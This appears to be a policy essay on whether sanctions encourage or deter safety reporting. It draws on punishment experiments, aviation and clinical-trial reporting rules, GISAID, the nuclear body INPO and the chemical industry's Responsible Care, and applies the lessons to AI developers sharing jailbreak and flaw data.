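Companies usually know who has punished them and can respond. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had just punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. An earlier version of the paper reports that contributions fell about as fast as they did without punishment.

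Roberts is more optimistic, because his calculations imply that a punisher can gain more than it loses by punishing. Suppose a unit of punishment costs the punisher p and the target q. Each contribution costs the contributor c, net of its own share of the return, and gives each other member b. In his model, a free rider responds to a penalty by making extra contributions that cost it as much as the penalty did. It therefore makes q/c extra contributions, which give the punisher bq/c. The punisher gains overall if bq/c exceeds p.

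In a group of three whose contributions are doubled and shared equally, contributing a token costs the contributor a net 1/3 of a token (c) and gives each other member 2/3 (b). If one token of punishment takes three from the target, the punisher gets back six tokens for each one it spends. Roberts notes that experimenters rarely justify this one-to-three ratio, and that the two sides' losses would be more equal if the target could retaliate. At a one-to-one ratio, the punisher would still get back two tokens for each one spent.

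That last result depends on the game. In the four-player game that Herrmann and colleagues used, c is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so a punisher gets back two tokens at the one-to-three ratio but only 0.67 at one to one. Retaliation would then make punishing a loss, which fits the reluctance Nikiforakis observed. The calculation also holds only if the free rider reforms and enough rounds remain for the punisher to benefit. A developer that exposes a rival might do a lot of damage with little harm to itself, but the rival could sue, publicise the accuser's own flaws or cut off its access to a model.

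### Punishing on mistaken evidence

In most of these games, players know who contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) removed that certainty in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*. Groups of three played 50 rounds, and each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a refusal to contribute. More severe punishment raised earnings when information was accurate. When it contained errors, punishment of ordinary severity lowered earnings, even over 50 rounds. Severe punishment with these errors raised cooperation just enough to cover its own cost, so groups earned about as much as those that could not punish.

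Small errors matter partly because a larger share of punishment falls on innocent players as cooperation rises. Suppose 90% of players contribute, but one-tenth of those contributions look like refusals. Then 9% of all players look guilty but are innocent, while 10% really did refuse, so nearly half of the apparent free riders are innocent. If cooperation rises to 95% with the same error rate, about two-thirds of them are innocent.

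Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, found that players remained very willing to punish when their information about others' contributions was inaccurate or even worthless. When errors were more than trivial, punishment no longer produced high cooperation and made groups worse off.

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, the only errors were ones that made contributors look like defectors. Among AI developers, a defector can also look like a contributor, for example when a company shares nine flaws and hides a tenth. Such errors protect defectors from punishment, so the results for AI developers could be worse than in the experiment.

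### When a penalty weakens the will to cooperate

A sanction can also change how people think about the choice to cooperate. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked participants to act as managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to limit emissions. A weak sanction for breaking the agreement produced less cooperation than no sanction. Participants who faced the sanction were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, and the penalty was too small to make breaking the agreement bad for business.

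A weak penalty increased cooperation among Shinada and Yamagishi's students but reduced it among Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants, who were playing managers and may therefore have been more likely to compare the fine with the cost of compliance. AI developers are more like the managers, so a token fine for withholding safety data could be worse than none.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness about doubled at those centres, but not at the other four. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine, but parents kept arriving late.

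Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. They also offer an explanation that relies less on moral norms, in which parents had not known how the centres might respond to lateness and learned from the fine that the response would be mild. Similarly, an AI developer that now fears an unpredictable public reaction to a concealed flaw might learn from a small, published fine that it can easily afford the official penalty. But ten day-care centres are a small sample, and the study tested only one modest fine, so it does not imply that a large one would have failed.

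Removing a penalty can also do harm. In *Undermining Trust and Cooperation* (2006), Mulder and colleagues found that people who had played under a sanction and then lost it trusted their group less than people who had never had one. Those who lost the sanction apparently attributed the others' earlier cooperation to the penalty rather than to goodwill. After a temporary penalty for AI developers expired, reluctant cooperators could therefore have less confidence in one another than they did before it began.

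Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *Cooperation without punishment*, object that punishment treats selfish free riders the same as those who hold back only because others do. They simulated a population of 100 conditional cooperators and replaced some of them with altruists who always contributed. Cooperation settled at about 65% with 20% altruists and about 80% with 30%. If one of six AI developers always shared its safety data, altruists would make up 17% of the group. The simulation assumes that everyone knows how many others cooperated in the last round, and that altruists keep contributing however much others exploit them, which would be hard for a company with shareholders.

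### Longer games and voluntary membership

Defenders of punishment reply that most experiments end too soon. Groups spend heavily on punishment at first to show that free riding has consequences, and may need many rounds to recover the cost. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the longer games, groups with punishment clearly earned more than groups without it, because they kept contributing and seldom needed to punish.

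Two later results limit this reply. Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate, although their games stopped at 30 rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players retaliate in almost any way and found no evidence that groups with punishment improved over time relative to groups without it. Groups that could punish earned more when players could not avenge a punishment. A long relationship among AI developers is therefore a reason to expect benefits from peer sanctions only if the developers can also prevent feuds.

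People may also respond better to sanctions they have chosen. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). In each of 30 rounds, 84 students chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. Its members contributed far more than the other group's, and by the end almost everyone had joined it and was contributing nearly everything.

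This is encouraging for a voluntary agreement with penalties, since a small group of committed developers might be able to start one and attract the rest. However, developers would have less reason to join than the students in the experiment had, because students who stayed outside received nothing from the fund that the members built up. An AI developer that stays outside a sharing agreement still benefits when the members prevent a disaster that would have damaged the whole industry, and it can read whatever they publish.

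### Peer punishment and central punishment

Revenge and the fear of retaliation arise because the players punish each other directly. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage from antisocial punishment as one reason modern states discourage revenge and punish offenders themselves. A company can lobby against a regulator or challenge it in court, but it cannot retaliate by withholding jailbreak data from it, and the regulator does not compete with the company to sell models.

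Battu and Rahwan point out that a central authority fails if running it costs more than the cooperation is worth. They add that members may stop paying for it when nobody seems to be free riding, so an effective authority could lose its funding. It may also know less than the people it supervises, since information gets lost or distorted before reaching it. Yamagishi's sanctioning fund avoided this information problem because the experimenter had perfect records of what everyone gave.

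A regulator of AI developers would have no such records. It could demand documents and interview staff more easily than a rival could, but if a company wrote nothing down about a flaw, the regulator could make the same mistakes as Ambrus and Greiner's players. Central punishment means rivals no longer punish each other, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence. Developers could use joint evaluations to uncover concealed flaws and leave an outside body to verify the evidence and impose the penalty. The company that reported the concealment would still be exposed to retaliation unless that body kept the reporting company's identity secret, which is difficult when only five companies could have made the report.

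## Whether sanctions raise or reduce reporting: aviation, clinical trials and virus data

In most of the experiments, punishers could see what each player had contributed. But a person who reports a safety problem controls what others see, and the problem is often their own mistake. Aviation authorities, medical journals and a virus database have used sanctions to influence what people disclose, and some have counted the results.

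### A fine for the mistake and a fine for silence

Suppose a pilot accidentally breaks a safety rule that carries a fine of 10. The authority will certainly know about the mistake if the pilot reports it, but has a one-in-ten chance of finding out otherwise. Reporting costs the pilot 10 and silence costs 1 on average, so the pilot stays silent. A larger fine for the mistake makes the problem worse. At 50, reporting costs 45 more than silence, instead of 9 more.

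The authority could add a second fine when it discovers a mistake that the pilot did not report. To make reporting worthwhile, this fine would have to be at least 90, nine times the fine for the mistake. Alternatively, it could reduce the first fine for pilots who report. If it lowers that fine from 10 to 1, a pilot does as well by reporting as by staying silent, even without the second fine.

If the authority fully waives the fine for pilots who report their mistakes, a larger fine gives pilots a stronger reason to report. A penalty for an accident should therefore reduce reporting only where reporting exposes someone to that penalty.

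### Reports that the regulator never sees

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, an AI developer that fixes a jailbreak and tells nobody leaves its rivals unaware of a danger it has already found.

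The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. They had reason to distrust the FAA. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA had begun collecting reports of near misses between aircraft in 1968 and promised immunity to those involved, but revoked it after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme in 1971.

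The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Eisenbraun says the number of reports rose about tenfold, but much of his evidence comes from congressional testimony by the heads of aviation associations, who were defending their members' immunity.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. NASA removes all identifying details from a report and returns a time-stamped strip bearing the reporter's name, without keeping a copy. The FAA does not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

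- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

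In the earlier example, confidentiality keeps the chance of discovery at one in ten, and the waiver removes the fine if the authority discovers the mistake. Reporting therefore protects pilots from a fine without making discovery more likely, so ASRS doesn't need to penalize silence. This protection is most valuable for mistakes that someone else may have witnessed. A pilot has less to gain from reporting a mistake made alone, and an AI developer that finds a flaw in its own unreleased model is in a similar position.

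### Narrowing the immunity

At first, a single report gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing this immunity while keeping the reports confidential. He said it had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

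According to Eisenbraun, Congressman John Burton calculated that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries to NASA, fewer than 6% concerned an incident that anyone had reported. The FAA eventually agreed to a compromise that protected only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation on record.

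ASRS continued after the change and received 8,841 reports a month in 2023, up from about 400 a month in its early days, according to a NASA programme briefing. This growth does not show that the narrower immunity was harmless, because the new rule gave each person involved in an incident a reason to file separately, which could raise the number of reports without revealing more incidents. Organisations can also now send NASA copies of reports from their own internal systems.

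Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of the early reports, or roughly 180 a month. In February 2026 they filed 266, although total monthly reports had grown about twentyfold. The FAA's waiver does not apply to controllers who are protected by a separate safety programme, which may explain why they now send so few of their reports to NASA.

### Denmark makes silence an offence

Danish pilots used to file reports without any protection from prosecution or publicity. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of some reports. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), whose author was a director there.

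Controllers were also hiding incidents. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) says they feared sanctions for losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close to each other, and were especially reluctant to report incidents for which they were partly responsible. It is based on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider.

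A new law that took effect in August 2001 required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report incidents, and they could be fined for failing to do so. Anyone who reported within 72 hours gained immunity from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity. An employer could still retrain a controller or take one off duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

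A report gives immunity only to the person who files it. If a controller causes an incident and the pilot reports it, the controller has immunity only after reporting it too. Controllers therefore have a stronger reason to report their mistakes when they expect pilots to report them, and vice versa. A similar rule could work for AI developers when two of them are likely to find the same flaw, but it would have little effect when only one can see the flaw.

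### How much reporting rose in Denmark

The best-known figures come from Naviair and were published in 2004 by GAIN Working Group E, part of an international network for sharing aviation safety information. The group reported that Danish controllers had filed 980 reports in the first year under the new law, up from 15 the year before. The aviation authority published its own figures in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at a conference of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

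| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports by controllers | 15 a year | 980 in the first year | Naviair |
| Losses of separation reported by controllers | 15 a year | 40 to 50 in the first year | Naviair |
| Pilots' reports of operational incidents | No figure published | Over 75% more | Danish aviation authority |
| Reports of all kinds | No figure published | 3,617 in 2002 | Danish aviation authority |

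The two organisations' figures for controllers roughly agree, since the authority attributed about 24% of its 3,617 reports, or some 870, to air traffic control. But the 65-fold increase overstates how much more candid controllers became, because the new rules required them to report many lesser events, such as equipment failures and small deviations from procedure. Reports of losses of separation, the incidents that controllers had been hiding, only about tripled.

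The increase in pilots' reports may partly have been a recovery from the fall after 1997. If their reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until the reform, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 figure. But the improvement lasted. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year up to March 2007.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the fine for not reporting, because Denmark introduced it together with the immunity and the guarantee of confidentiality. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically, set up a department with six investigators and began telling people who reported what it had learned from their reports. Any of these changes could have increased reporting without a fine.

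The evidence that exposure reduces reporting is better. Danish reports halved after the forced disclosure, before the government had changed anything else in the system. In the Netherlands, an airliner taking off from Amsterdam in 1998 had to stop because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' reports of incidents then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

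Dutch and Danish officials both wanted stronger protection for reporters, and neither country had a comparison group. Even so, the two falls in reporting and the collapse of the FAA's early scheme all followed a loss of protection. In the Dutch case, the prospect of a trial seems to have been enough to deter people from reporting.

### More reports and greater safety

A rise in reports can mean that people have become more honest or that more things are going wrong, so almost any trend can be interpreted as success. When ASRS reports were on course to exceed 100,000 in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in its members' reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though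 the foundation plans to check whether people have grown tired of reporting.

Safety can also improve without more reporting. FlightGlobal reported that an audit for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had found improvements in every aspect of safety except the rate of incident reporting and data sharing. A Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal believed that controllers probably left more than ten incidents unreported for each one they reported.

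The value of reports is easier to judge by what people do with them. Two pilots told ASRS that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them to fly at 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was higher, 4,800 feet in one case. NASA issued an alert, and the FAA changed its procedures. NASA has sent more than 8,150 such alerts to organisations that could act on them, but it says the number of accidents they prevented cannot be known.

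Reports in Denmark drew attention to aircraft entering runways without permission, and the aviation authority began a campaign against these incursions in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Total reports of all kinds did not fall sharply over this period, so the later drop probably reflects fewer incursions, although private pilots may have become less willing to report them.

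The Frontier Model Forum could publish similar evidence by reporting how many jailbreaks shared by one member led another to fix its model. Readers would learn little from the total number exchanged, since one company could inflate it with trivial findings.

### Mandatory and voluntary channels

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that one system rarely works well both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest that AI may need a separate system for each purpose.

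Mandatory systems usually cover serious harm, and they can supply most of what a regulator knows. In one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers that were legally required to report supplied 90% of the reports in a US database of problems with medical products. But serious harm is rare. In a hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Voluntary systems can collect the harmless incidents, which may reveal a danger before it injures anyone.

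People may not use a voluntary reporting system even if it protects them. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Pilots can report to ASRS without their employer's permission, but the railway system depended on companies agreeing to join, as a system for AI developers would. Wei and Heim add that few AI workers belong to unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

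A legal duty to report can also fail if it is unclear or leaves loopholes. When US car manufacturers faced unclear rules about which defects to disclose, some denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. State laws on data breaches often exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. He also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. These results are unusually useful because they measure harm to the public rather than the number of reports. They suggest that a duty to report can make companies more careful as well as more open, at least when lawmakers define it precisely.

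Wei and Heim note that companies may also document less if they fear that plaintiffs will use the documents in court. Keeping reports out of court could help, since 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But this protection can make it harder for victims to prove what went wrong.

### Clinical trials: refused papers and unused fines

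Clinical trials offer a better test of penalties for not reporting, because the main reforms punished sponsors for hiding trials without changing the consequences of a bad result. A drug company that publishes only its favourable trials makes its drug look better than it is. If the company must list each trial in a public registry when it begins, others can see which results are missing.

In September 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish unregistered trials. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting patients after 1 July 2005, and researchers with trials already under way had until 13 September to register them. Deborah Zarin and two colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

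The timing strongly suggests that the journals' threat worked, though sponsors also faced other pressure. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 for concealing trials of an antidepressant in children, and the scandal had made secrecy more damaging. Much of the increase in registrations came from older trials added before the deadline.

Editors could enforce the rule easily because researchers had to submit a trial to them to publish it, and they could check the registry within minutes. A refusal also denied researchers a publication they badly wanted. Sponsors who never meant to publish a trial had less to fear. Similarly, an AI developer that hides a jailbreak does not need its rivals' approval, so a refusal by a standards body would work only if developers needed that body's certificate to sell their models.

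Registering a trial did not guarantee useful information. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and found that researchers had adequately registered only 45.5% of them, meaning they registered the trial before it ended and clearly stated its main outcome. A vague entry lets researchers choose the most flattering outcome later. Similarly, an AI developer could satisfy a duty to share by describing a flaw too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it.

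A US law of 2007 went further and required sponsors of many trials to post their results, usually within a year of completion. It allowed fines of up to 10,000 dollars a day. Two audits measured compliance:

| Audit | Trials examined | Results posted on time | Results posted at all by the time of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2015) | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |

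The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had issued only a few of these notices and had not imposed a fine.

Compliance was much higher in the second audit, even though the FDA had fined nobody. The audits covered different groups of trials, and a more detailed regulation took effect between them. Journalists and researchers had also begun publicly naming sponsors with missing results. In both audits, companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. This is some evidence that businesses can respond to a penalty even when it goes unused, although companies also have larger staffs to handle the paperwork.

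However, the fine did not produce general compliance. Most sponsors in the second audit still missed the deadline. Anyone could check the registry to see which results were late, so the FDA had the evidence that a regulator looking for hidden AI flaws would often lack, but it chose not to impose the penalty. A law that threatens AI developers with fines for silence could also fail because the regulator doesn't enforce it, and reluctant cooperators would have little reason to trust it once they saw rivals miss deadlines without consequence.

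### Virus data and the loss of access

Scientists who share virus sequences worry more about others profiting from their work than about punishment. Around 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, which opened its database in 2008, tried to reassure such contributors. Users must agree to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them and not pass the data to non-users. GISAID can suspend anyone who breaks this agreement.

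This sanction targets misuse of shared data. By early 2023, laboratories had deposited more than 15 million coronavirus genomes in GISAID, so its conditions did not prevent large-scale sharing. It is much harder to tell whether the threat of suspension encouraged sharing, because governments paid for a great deal of sequencing during the pandemic and databases without such conditions also received millions of genomes.

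In March 2023 an international group of scientists found that Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. The group downloaded the data and published an analysis. GISAID suspended the scientists' access, saying they had broken the agreement by publishing before the researchers who had supplied the data. The scientists denied this and said they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team.

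The Chinese researchers had collected the market samples about three years earlier, but this delay broke no GISAID rule. GISAID's sanctions apply only to what people do with data after someone shares it, so the scientists who lost access were those who had published information of urgent public interest. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use one another's findings could have the same effect if the Forum enforced them without also punishing concealment.

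*Science* reported in April 2023 that other researchers had also complained of losing access to GISAID without a clear explanation, and that some were afraid to criticise it. GISAID wrote the access agreement, decided who had broken it and controlled data that many scientists needed for their work. Some of these decisions may have been right, but suspended users could not appeal to an independent body. An independent appeal would matter even more in a forum of AI developers that could suspend its members, because a mistaken suspension would also put the suspended member's users at risk.

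## How rivals have policed each other: nuclear power, chemicals, sugar and treaties

Pilots, drug companies and virus researchers answered to a regulator, a journal or the owner of a database. In nuclear power, chemicals and sugar refining, competitors set up their own bodies to watch one another. Governments similarly watch one another under treaties that no court can reliably enforce.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

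In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was still losing coolant. The reactor suffered no serious damage because it was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both knew about the incident, but neither gave other operators a clear warning. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

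By the end of that year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every commercial reactor operator joined. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and human errors, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends recommendations to all plants. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, also visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (the best) to 5.

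INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with those of their peers. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the result a surprising success for self-regulation. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes this success to top executives' involvement and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to federal power or expensive penalties. One utility's chairman told the journal that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about two units at another of his power stations.

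A bad grade can also cost a utility money. The NRC requires operators to insure their plants against damage, and most buy that insurance from a company the utilities own jointly. This insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Expulsion from INPO would therefore threaten a utility's ability to run its reactors.

Reactor performance improved greatly after 1979. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period.

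### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was a hard test of INPO's private criticism. In a December 1984 evaluation, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no violation.

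On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty (Philadelphia Electric Company, *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, 1988). INPO had identified the plant's decline 27 months earlier.

INPO then pressed for changes at the top of the company. In a letter to the utility, it reviewed the plant's history of problems, which it had discussed with a special oversight committee in August 1987, and blamed the corporate organisation as well as the plant. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, strongly criticised the utility's management and its reorganisation plan, according to Three Mile Island Alert. The company's president resigned on 3 February, after INPO called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" in a report.

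Private criticism failed for more than two years while the plant kept running. It led to a senior executive's removal within a year of the shutdown, when the company needed to convince the NRC that it had changed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox borrow Rees's phrase for the NRC's role, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could keep its reviews private because everyone knew that it might share them with the NRC.

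The watchdog group POGO doubts that the NRC was much of a threat. The group's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at Davis-Besse for years, until workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

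### Why one accident hurts every operator

Rees's title refers to how each nuclear operator depends on the others to be careful. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed expensive new requirements on plants that had done nothing wrong, and public opposition to reactors grew. American law also requires all the other operators to contribute if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the operator's own liability insurance, up to a limit that is now more than 100 million dollars per reactor.

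AI developers share part of this problem, because a disaster at one could bring hurried legislation against all of them. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another to run its reactors better. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival within a day, so a developer may gain from another's accident.

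Lawmakers could strengthen the common interest by making AI developers pay into a similar pool, but the contributions would have to be large. If each developer owed 150 million dollars after a major accident at a rival, and withholding a warning raised the chance of one by one percentage point, staying silent would add only 1.5 million dollars to the developer's expected costs, which is trivial compared with a lead worth billions. Pooling also spreads the cost of an accident, so the company that caused it would have less reason to be careful unless it had to pay a large share first.

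Even the nuclear industry can't count on newcomers to accept this common fate. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO has had little communication with some new reactor vendors, many of which design very small reactors. An accident at one of those reactors could damage public trust in the plants INPO inspects. The Frontier Model Forum has the same weakness with developers outside its membership.

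### Responsible Care without penalties

The American chemical industry also feared for its collective reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

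In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but let each choose how much. Members graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel persistent offenders but had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote.

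Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in the programme early on. Each member would benefit if the others cleaned up, whether or not it did so itself.

King and Lenox tested what happened, using government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be larger and better known, but they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. King and Lenox suggest that such companies needed the programme's protection more, since membership could help them look responsible after an accident or in court.

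From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. Their safest conclusion is that they found no sign of a benefit from membership.

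They also compared the years before and after the programme began. The table shows their estimates of the increase, in percentage points a year, in the rate at which companies or plants cut emissions.

| Estimate | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, allowing for lasting differences between them | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, allowing for lasting differences between them | 19.3 | 10.7 |

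Non-members sped up more than members in every version. This may be because Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the companies outside it, because members had reported their emissions more fully at the start, or because members had already made the easy cuts.

King and Lenox call the chemical industry's reputation a commons, because every company uses it and any company can damage it. Chemical companies suffer from another member's pollution only if the public finds out, whereas fishermen who share a lake suffer directly when someone overfishes it. The companies' association can therefore protect them by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. A forum of AI developers could similarly improve its image instead of its members' sharing of safety data, since members would benefit from looking open with one another whether or not they were.

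### Who joins, and what membership changes

Comparisons like these can mislead if the companies that join are those that expect difficulty in cutting pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using the pressures to join that a company faces at its other plants. If local politics in New Jersey push a chemical company to join Responsible Care, its Louisiana plant is covered too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method assumes that a technical improvement at one plant doesn't make improvements at the others much cheaper.

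A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership did not, on average, reduce pollution relative to output. Some estimates in an early version showed a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution, and the final version put the increase in total pollution intensity at about 15%. The size of the estimated increase varies with the method.

Accidents are an exception. The same two economists estimated that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year over the same period, depending on the statistical method. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and is hard to hide, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Members could therefore benefit from following advice on preventing explosions, even with no penalty for ignoring it. An AI safety forum might similarly help its members fix flaws that embarrass them,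 but do little to get them to share findings that would mainly help a rival.

### Inspectors without penalties

The programme's spokesman answered critics by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other plants before and after that change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant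 effect. These results do not rule out a small improvement, but they are disappointing for a reform that many critics had wanted.

King had been more hopeful about outside checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that effective programmes often combine third-party compliance checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care added auditors but faced little additional pressure. The auditors also certified that a company had the required management system, which it could have without cutting emissions. External auditors at AI companies could have the same problem if they only confirm that a procedure for sharing flaws exists.

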